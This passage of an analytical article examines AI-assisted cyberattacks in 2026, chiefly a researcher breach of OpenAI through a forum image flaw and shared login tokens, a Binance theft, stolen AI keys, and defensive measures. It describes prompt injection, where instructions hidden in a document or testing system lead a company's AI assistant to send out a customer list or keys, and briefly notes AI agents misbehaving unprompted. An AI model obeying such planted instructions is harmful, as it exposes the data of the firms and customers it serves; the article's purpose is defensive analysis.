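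Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal argues that only the victim's AI was new. He said the poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission were all familiar, and that "none of it required a model." Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so a theft that began with a fake interview is good for its business. His argument still fits Binance's account better than the others, and the Bybit theft shows that the same group could steal on a huge scale when AI models were far weaker.

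But Segal has shown only that the hackers could have managed without AI. A victim's records do not show who or what wrote the malware, and Roberts reports that the attackers destroyed some of the records. Binance has said little about what its AI tool did. If the tool itself had access to the other engineers' machines, it resembles the Codex account that gave Hacktron access to OpenAI's code. If it only helped the attackers find their way around, they would probably have reached those machines without it.

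Roberts concludes that if North Korea can rob Binance, it can rob banks, credit unions and nearly anyone else online. It has the ability, but these attackers spent almost five months and held two rounds of fake interviews to rob one victim, for a prize of $6.3 billion. Nobody is likely to put that much effort into breaking into a furniture maker.

### Helping the attacker or widening the target

"AI hack" can mean that an AI helped the attacker, or that the victim's AI accounts and tools gave the attacker more to reach. In many attacks called AI hacks, AI was incidental or nobody knows whether it played a part.

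| Case | Did AI help the attacker? | Did the victims' AI give the attacker more to reach or use? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Yes, mainly with the exploit | Yes, an employee's Codex account |
| OALABS's amateur | Yes, with almost everything | Yes, a stolen copy of Claude Code |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Yes | Yes, stolen AI keys |
| Binance | Unknown | Yes, an internal AI tool |
| TanStack at OpenAI | No evidence | No evidence |

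A company can do little about attackers' AI except expect more attacks and faster ones. It has much more control over its own AI. A furniture maker, for example, decides whether its AI assistant may read every customer's file, and can withdraw that access at any time. An AI policy would not have helped where AI was incidental to the attack, as it apparently was with TanStack.

The "stolen AI keys" in the table are API keys, codes that let a program use an AI service at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a key or use it for further attacks without paying, and that the activity appears under the owner's name. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. In February, OALABS's amateur similarly copied a web developer's whole server,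 which had Claude Code on it. The logs record the theft because he used Claude to carry it out.

This gives criminals a reason to attack companies that have nothing else worth stealing, including small firms that might assume their data interests nobody. A small firm's AI key is as useful to a hacker as a bank's, at least until the firm sees the charges on its bill.

An attacker may not need to steal a login. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026), a column for a Korean news site, the lawyer 이광욱 (Lee Kwang-wook) describes how a criminal can hide an instruction in a document that a company's AI assistant has to summarise, such as a sentence telling it to send out the customer list. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking criminal using this method against AI companies. He got the keys from one company's automated testing system by planting instructions in it, then tried similar attacks on about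 thirty other companies within four days. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

### What the case reports miss

OALABS could study the amateur because he was careless, and Talos relied on logs that hackers had exposed by accident. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so these studies probably make hackers who use AI look less competent than they are.

The way each group collects evidence also affects which AI models it finds. Talos studied traces left by users of cloud services such as Claude Code and Codex, so it is unsurprising that it found mostly closed models. Anthropic can watch only its own customers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer appears in neither collection. OALABS thinks less restricted models could probably have done most of what the amateur it studied needed.

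Victims see the damage but not the tools the attacker used, so people infer the use of AI from how sophisticated the attack was. After two large cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026, an investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs told the Miami Herald that such a leap in sophistication made AI help highly likely. A similar inference has been made about Binance, with the admission that nobody has confirmed it. The inference is weak when the suspects are North Korean groups, which had years of practice before these models existed.

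The companies that report attacks have an interest in how they describe them. A company that has lost money looks better if its attackers seem extraordinary, and a security firm sells more if attackers seem widespread. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they show what attackers have managed to do but not how often it happens.

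### Whether breaches have become more frequent

There seems to be no systematic count of breaches for 2026 that would answer this, and the substitutes are poor. Money lost is the easiest measure, but a few large thefts can dominate the total. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) puts the cryptocurrency industry's losses to exploits in April at $630 million. The two thefts that worried TRM Labs account for almost $600 million of that. Similar attacks seemed to have become less frequent by July, though many people had expected a surge. Binance alone then lost ten times the industry's April total in one day.

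Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, told the Oxford Union in November that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Without a figure for earlier years, his estimate doesn't show whether hacks are becoming more or less frequent, and he has an obvious reason to present them as an everyday hazard.

Cyberattacks seem to have been worse in the autumn of 2026 than in the summer, and the security industry called the wave "Black October". *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' view that new AI models were driving the wave, while hackers only supervised their AI agents. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) describes further attacks in November, when hackers reportedly broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main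 cloud platform. The label "Black October" is loose, however. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) includes under it both the abuse of a ten-year-old flaw and AI agents that misbehaved without a criminal directing them. All three articles appeared in Fortune, so they are not independent support for Fortune's warning.

The best sign of a real increase comes from the firms that companies call after a break-in. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that several were turning victims away. The Israeli firm Sygnia reached full capacity on 29 October, with calls from Asia, the United States and Europe. Such firms benefit from looking busy, but they earn nothing from clients they refuse. However, a handful of large cases can occupy all of a firm's specialists. The NCSC also described a "marked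 rise" since September, though neither source shows how much of the increase is due to AI.

Ransomware gangs were overloaded too, according to the same article. If so, they were breaking into companies faster than they could extort them. The amateur OALABS described had a similar problem on a smaller scale, with data from 14 companies and no evident way to sell it. These limits may protect some victims from the worst of a breach for now, but gangs could also hand the negotiations to an AI.

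## How OpenAI responded and what would have stopped the attack

OpenAI received Hacktron's report early on a Saturday, California time, and confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. The company narrowed the permissions of forum tokens so that new ones would no longer give access to ChatGPT accounts. Existing tokens might have kept working until they expired, so OpenAI also revoked the affected ones and ended the sessions that depended on them.

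Neither step could undo anything an earlier intruder had done, so the company also had to review the activity in its GitHub account. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the researchers' pull request, according to *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), 中新经纬's Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

Discourse and Hacktron disagree about when Discourse fixed the flaw in its forum software. According to 中新经纬, Discourse says it fixed the flaw on 25 July, the day it heard of the problem. rootxharsh and colleagues write that the fix was ready on 27 July. This is only a guess, but both could be right if Discourse first protected the forums on its own servers, perhaps by refusing iPhone photos, then took two more days to prepare an update for everyone else. The later date is the one that matters for organisations that run their own Discourse forum.

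### Security work from August to November

OpenAI's wider effort had more to do with its own models' attack on Hugging Face. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called that attack a watershed and admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems. The essay is undated and doesn't mention Hacktron's breach, but it refers to an AI model due at the end of August, so he wrote it before the breach became public.

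According to the essay, Codex checks changes to OpenAI's code for flaws, and AI models sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI also uses models to continuously probe its systems for ways in. Brockman wants this probing to find "overly privileged identities, or unintentional trust boundaries". The login flaw that three outsiders found in July fits that description. OpenAI puts the rest of its effort into older protections, such as dividing up the network and giving each account only the access it needs.

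第一财经 reports that OpenAI at one point moved about 25% of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they found and fixed some serious problems. 中新经纬 notes that Brockman spoke about this audit in the week the press began to cover Hacktron's breach, but neither article dates the move. Although both articles are about Hacktron's breach, the Hugging Face attack is more likely to have been the main cause of the move, because it started inside OpenAI's own research systems and gave Brockman's essay its urgency.

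*Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 November that OpenAI was raising its bug bounty rewards. On 6 November, OpenAI announced a partnership with Hacktron, according to *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (EconoTimes, 2026). The partnership is separate from a "Cathedral" security sprint announced four days earlier. Hacktron is to assess whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services, and the forum was one such service.

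The partnership gives Hacktron a commercial reason to soften any criticism of OpenAI. Hacktron's account of the breach appeared almost two months before the partnership, so it was probably unaffected, unless the two companies were already talking.

### The $6,500 reward

OpenAI's $6,500 reward looks tiny beside the value of its source code. Trent quotes the commentator Theo Jaffee, who argued that the researchers could have got far more by selling their route to someone who wanted to copy the whole monorepo. Jaffee put the price at "1,000 times" the reward, which would be $6.5 million, and also at "$100 million". Trent doesn't defend either figure, but he objects to how little bounties pay compared with the value of what they protect.

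OpenAI says its programme excluded the forum, so it paid only for the flaw in its own login system. That explains why it paid nothing for the image flaw, but not why it paid $6,500 for the login flaw. Paganini (2023) reported in *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program* that the programme offered up to $20,000 at launch and let researchers test logins. OpenAI later announced a five-fold increase in the reward, according to a headline on the technology site ITPro, listed beside Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. If the increase applied to the maximum, OpenAI could have paid up to $100,000, and it paid 6.5% of that.

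OpenAI may have had a good reason for not paying more. An attacker could use the login flaw only if they already controlled a service that received the tokens, and bounty programmes often pay less for flaws with a difficult precondition. But OpenAI took the flaw seriously enough to fix it on a Saturday, and it could have paid more without breaking its own rules.

The comparison with a black-market price is weaker. The $100 million looks more like an estimate of what the code is worth than of what a buyer would pay for a way to access it. Such access is a poor purchase because it can stop working within a day of someone noticing it, as it did here. The seller also risks prison, and most security researchers would refuse to sell at any price, so a bounty only has to compete with other legal work. By that standard, $6,500 is still low for three specialists who had spent a few months studying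 AI companies, though it is not absurd next to the $10,000 a Google programme pays for an exploit in Chrome's V8 engine.

Hacktron also earned publicity and, in the end, a partnership. A student who reported the same flaw might have got only the money.

### Whether the researchers had permission

第一财经 calls the whole operation an authorised test, and *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes it as part of a bug-hunting programme. 中新经纬 says OpenAI's programme offers researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to hold them liable for trying to break in.

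The attack on the forum fell outside OpenAI's programme. OpenAI writes the programme's rules and said the forum was excluded, and Hacktron printed that statement without disputing it. The researchers took part in the programme, but a safe harbour normally protects only work that follows the rules. OpenAI also could not approve an attack on a server that Discourse ran. Discourse has its own programme through HackerOne, and Hacktron reported the image flaw there. It is doubtful that Discourse's rules allowed attacks on a customer's live forum. Even if they did, the team did not need to attack one to prove the image flaw, because it had already broken into its own test forum at Discourse's hosting service.

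It is less clear whether the researchers had permission to test the login flaw. OpenAI accepted the finding and paid for it, but the researchers had tested it with tokens from a server they were not supposed to enter, and they used an employee's account hours after first reporting the problem. The Hacker News calls the episode security research and not a real-world attack, which fairly describes the team's purpose but does not settle whether they had permission. The break-in at the forum was unauthorised, and OpenAI tolerated the rest afterwards.

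Excluding the forum was reasonable, but it kept researchers who obeyed the rules away from where this attack began, while criminals had no reason to avoid it. The partnership with Hacktron could partly solve this problem, although Hacktron will still need outside companies' consent before it tests their servers.

### Stopping the attack at the forum

Discourse strengthened the sandboxing of its image processing after the breach. The server opens each uploaded picture in an isolated process that has no access to the network, other files or login tokens, then discards it. Hacktron's exploit could still have taken over the decoder, but the researchers would have found nothing useful there. Trent recommends sandboxing for every program that opens files from strangers.

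Setting up a sandbox takes some engineering work and may slow uploads a little. An attacker with a second flaw may be able to escape the sandbox, and it doesn't protect against flaws in other parts of the forum. A company that rents its forum can't install a sandbox itself and has to ask the supplier whether one exists.

Faster updates, which the NCSC recommends, would not have prevented the break-in, because Debian released its repaired package only afterward. Trent wants software suppliers to copy security fixes into their old versions even when the original developers forgot to label them as such. Finding those unlabeled fixes takes more reading than a person can do, but a model can do much of it, as Opus 4.8's search of Debian's libheif showed. Installing the newest version isn't always safe either, since libheif 1.22.0 introduced the transparency flaw.

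The easiest measure at this stage is to alert engineers when a server's image decoder starts failing unusually often. An alert probably would not have saved OpenAI's forum. The researchers had rehearsed on two other copies of Discourse, so they may have caused few crashes on the real one, and they took it over within an hour, late on a Friday evening in California. A rule that automatically blocks uploads after several failures would have had a better chance, because it would not have depended on an engineer seeing the alert in time. However, it would annoy a few customers with damaged photos, and a patient attacker could avoid it by spreading the attempts over many accounts.

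### Stopping it at the login

Limiting each token to one service was the most important measure. With that limit in place, Hacktron's team would still have found employees' tokens on the forum server, but the tokens would not have worked on ChatGPT.

OpenAI made this kind of fix in less than a day. An older company might need longer, because some of its internal tools may depend on sharing tokens and would stop working. The limit on tokens also doesn't help if a thief steals the right one, for example by using malware on an employee's laptop to take the token for ChatGPT itself.

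Trent would go further and keep forum identities separate from employees' work accounts. A mistake in the token settings would then do much less harm, because the tokens on the forum server would not belong to anyone's work account. However, the company would have to close another account whenever somebody left, and staff who used the same password for both accounts would undo some of the benefit.

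Another option is to require a fresh login before sensitive actions, as many banks do before a large transfer. Someone with a stolen token would then also need the employee's fingerprint or security key. A check when connecting Codex to GitHub would have come too early, because the OpenAI employee had already connected them. Codex would have had to require another login when someone used the account from an unfamiliar device. The check must also be separate from the faulty login, or the stolen token might satisfy it.

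Such checks fit badly with coding agents, which are useful partly because they can work unattended for hours. If an agent asks for a fingerprint twenty times a day, people will approve the requests without reading them. Requiring a fingerprint only for new devices and changes to important code is a reasonable compromise, but it won't stop a thief who reads files through malware on the employee's usual computer.

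### Limiting the coding agent

Once an intruder has an employee's account, the damage depends on what the agent connected to it can do. Erik Avakian, the former Pennsylvania security chief, told Plumb that companies should start with the credential instead of the agent. They should find out which login or key each agent uses, then list what it lets the agent read, change and connect to. He would give each agent its own identity, so that it doesn't inherit all of its user's permissions. A company can then restrict or switch off the agent without locking out the user.

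GitHub already offers most of the necessary settings, but they would have helped OpenAI to very different degrees:

| Setting | Effect on Hacktron's route |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | Blocks the pull request, but not the reading of code |
| Mandatory review before a change takes effect | Protects the code from tampering, but not from theft |
| Access to selected repositories only | Little effect, because a monorepo counts as one repository |
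| Tokens that expire after an hour | Little effect, because Codex can obtain a new one |

The hour-long tokens help more against an attacker who steals a token to use elsewhere. An earlier flaw in Codex let attackers expose a user's GitHub token by hiding commands behind characters that look like ordinary spaces, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), a warning from Thailand's national cybersecurity team. OpenAI learned of the flaw on 16 December 2025 and released a first patch within a week.

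The only thorough way to limit read access within a monorepo is to split it. Avakian advises this when two pieces of code need different protection. The analyst Carmi Levy, also quoted by Plumb, calls a monorepo a "monolithic target" when one identity has broad access to it. But splitting a repository with more than a million pull requests and discussion threads would be a huge job, and developers and their agents would lose the convenience of keeping everything in one place. A young company can split its code with almost no work.

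### A firm with 200 employees

The value of these measures is easier to see at an ordinary company, such as a hypothetical software firm with 200 employees, a customer support forum, one login for all its systems and a coding agent connected to its 40 code repositories. Sixty employees have recently signed in to the forum, including 15 developers whose agents can read every repository. The firm's login has the same flaw that OpenAI's had.

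An intruder who takes over the forum can read its private messages and copy its customer list. With the tokens on the server, they can also get into 60 employee accounts, and through any one of the 15 developers' agents they can read all the firm's code.

The firm considers limiting forum tokens to the forum and each developer's agent to the three repositories the developer works on.

With only the second change, the number of repositories the intruder can read depends on how much the developers' work overlaps. If the 15 developers belong to three teams, and each team uses only its own three repositories, the intruder can read 9 of the 40. If each developer instead works on a random three, the chance that none of the 15 agents can read a given repository is (37/40)^15, or about 31%, so the intruder can expect to read about 28. Limits on individual agents protect much less when somebody can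 take over many accounts at once.

The first change keeps the intruder out of all 60 accounts. The second matters if a developer loses a password in some other way. The last column of the table covers that case, with one stolen developer account and no attack on the forum.

| Changes made | Employee accounts open from the forum | Repositories open from the forum | Repositories open from one stolen developer account |
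|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent limits only | 60 | 9 to 28 | 3 |
| Forum-only tokens only | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the firm kept everything in one monorepo, the second change would not reduce what an intruder could read at all.

Neither change protects the forum. The intruder still has the customer list and can post as the firm's support staff, perhaps with a link to a fake login page. For a firm whose customers discuss confidential problems in private messages, this access to the forum may be the worst part of the breach.

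The first change probably takes a day or two, most of it spent checking that nothing else breaks. The second takes about as long to set up, then causes a small nuisance whenever a developer moves to another project. Many firms of this size may already have the first in place, because they usually rent their login system from a large provider, and such systems normally issue a separate token for each service. OpenAI had its own login system, so it had to get this right itself.

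### Whether AI will favour defenders

Brockman thinks AI could make the internet safer than it has ever been. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then fix it. He tried this on his personal website, which is simple and has little to attack. ChatGPT found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. Among other things, it stopped strangers from sending forged emails in his name.

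He expects larger gains from new software. OpenAI is training models to write code that is more secure than any human's, and models can also help prove mathematically that a program lacks certain flaws. A decoder proven never to write outside its own memory would have stopped Hacktron's attack at the first step.

Defenders may also get the best models first. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives organisations and governments unreleased models for defensive work, and has 16 large security vendors as partners, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that these partners can look for vulnerabilities in a customer's systems and help repair them, which could benefit a small firm without security staff. But Brockman concedes that open-weight models with hacking skills are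 only a few months behind, so the head start is short.

Brockman helps run a company that sells these tools, and several of his ten recommendations to other firms involve OpenAI's products, though he says competitors' tools would serve as well. His advice to examine internet-facing services and login systems first was also sound for OpenAI, because the attack used one of each.

The strongest reply to him is that the defenders' problem in this case was installing a fix, not finding the flaw. The developers of libheif had fixed the forum's flaw a year before the attack, but the fix had not reached the server. A published fix also shows attackers where the old flaw is. If users install a fix D days after it becomes public, and attackers need E days to turn it into an exploit, users are exposed for D − E days, or not at all if they install the fix before the exploit is ready.

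Debian took 81 days to deliver its fixed version of libheif after the flaw received an official number. An exploit that took a month of expert work would leave users exposed for 51 of those days, but one that took about two days, as Hacktron's did, would leave them exposed for 79. Even if Debian halved its delay, the faster exploit would still leave users exposed for more than five weeks. AI has already sped up attackers' work, but defenders spend much of their time on testing, approval and waiting for suppliers, which a better model doesn't automatically speed up. Brockman could let ChatGPT rebuild his website in an hour because nobody else depended on it.

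Mathematical proofs have a limit too, because they show only that a program does what its specification requires. OpenAI's login system may have worked exactly as configured. A proof could have exposed the flaw only if someone had first written down the rule that a forum token must never give access to a ChatGPT account. Brockman's plan to test such rules continuously is sensible, but it depends on people thinking of the right rules.

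OpenAI's audit supports both sides. It shows that a determined search finds serious problems, but also that such problems remained at one of the companies with the best access to these models. The audit occupied about a quarter of the production engineers for a time. If the firm with 200 employees has 50 developers, it would have to take 12 or 13 of them off their normal work to match that.

Brockman is probably right about software that hasn't been written yet. But over the next year or two, attackers are likely to gain more wherever companies depend on old code and slow suppliers. Brockman's own advice that companies act within months is consistent with this. Few firms with 200 employees will ever prove an image decoder correct, so they will have to wait for Debian or Discourse to supply a safer one. Until then, they can block iPhone photo uploads and check what their forum's tokens give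 access to.
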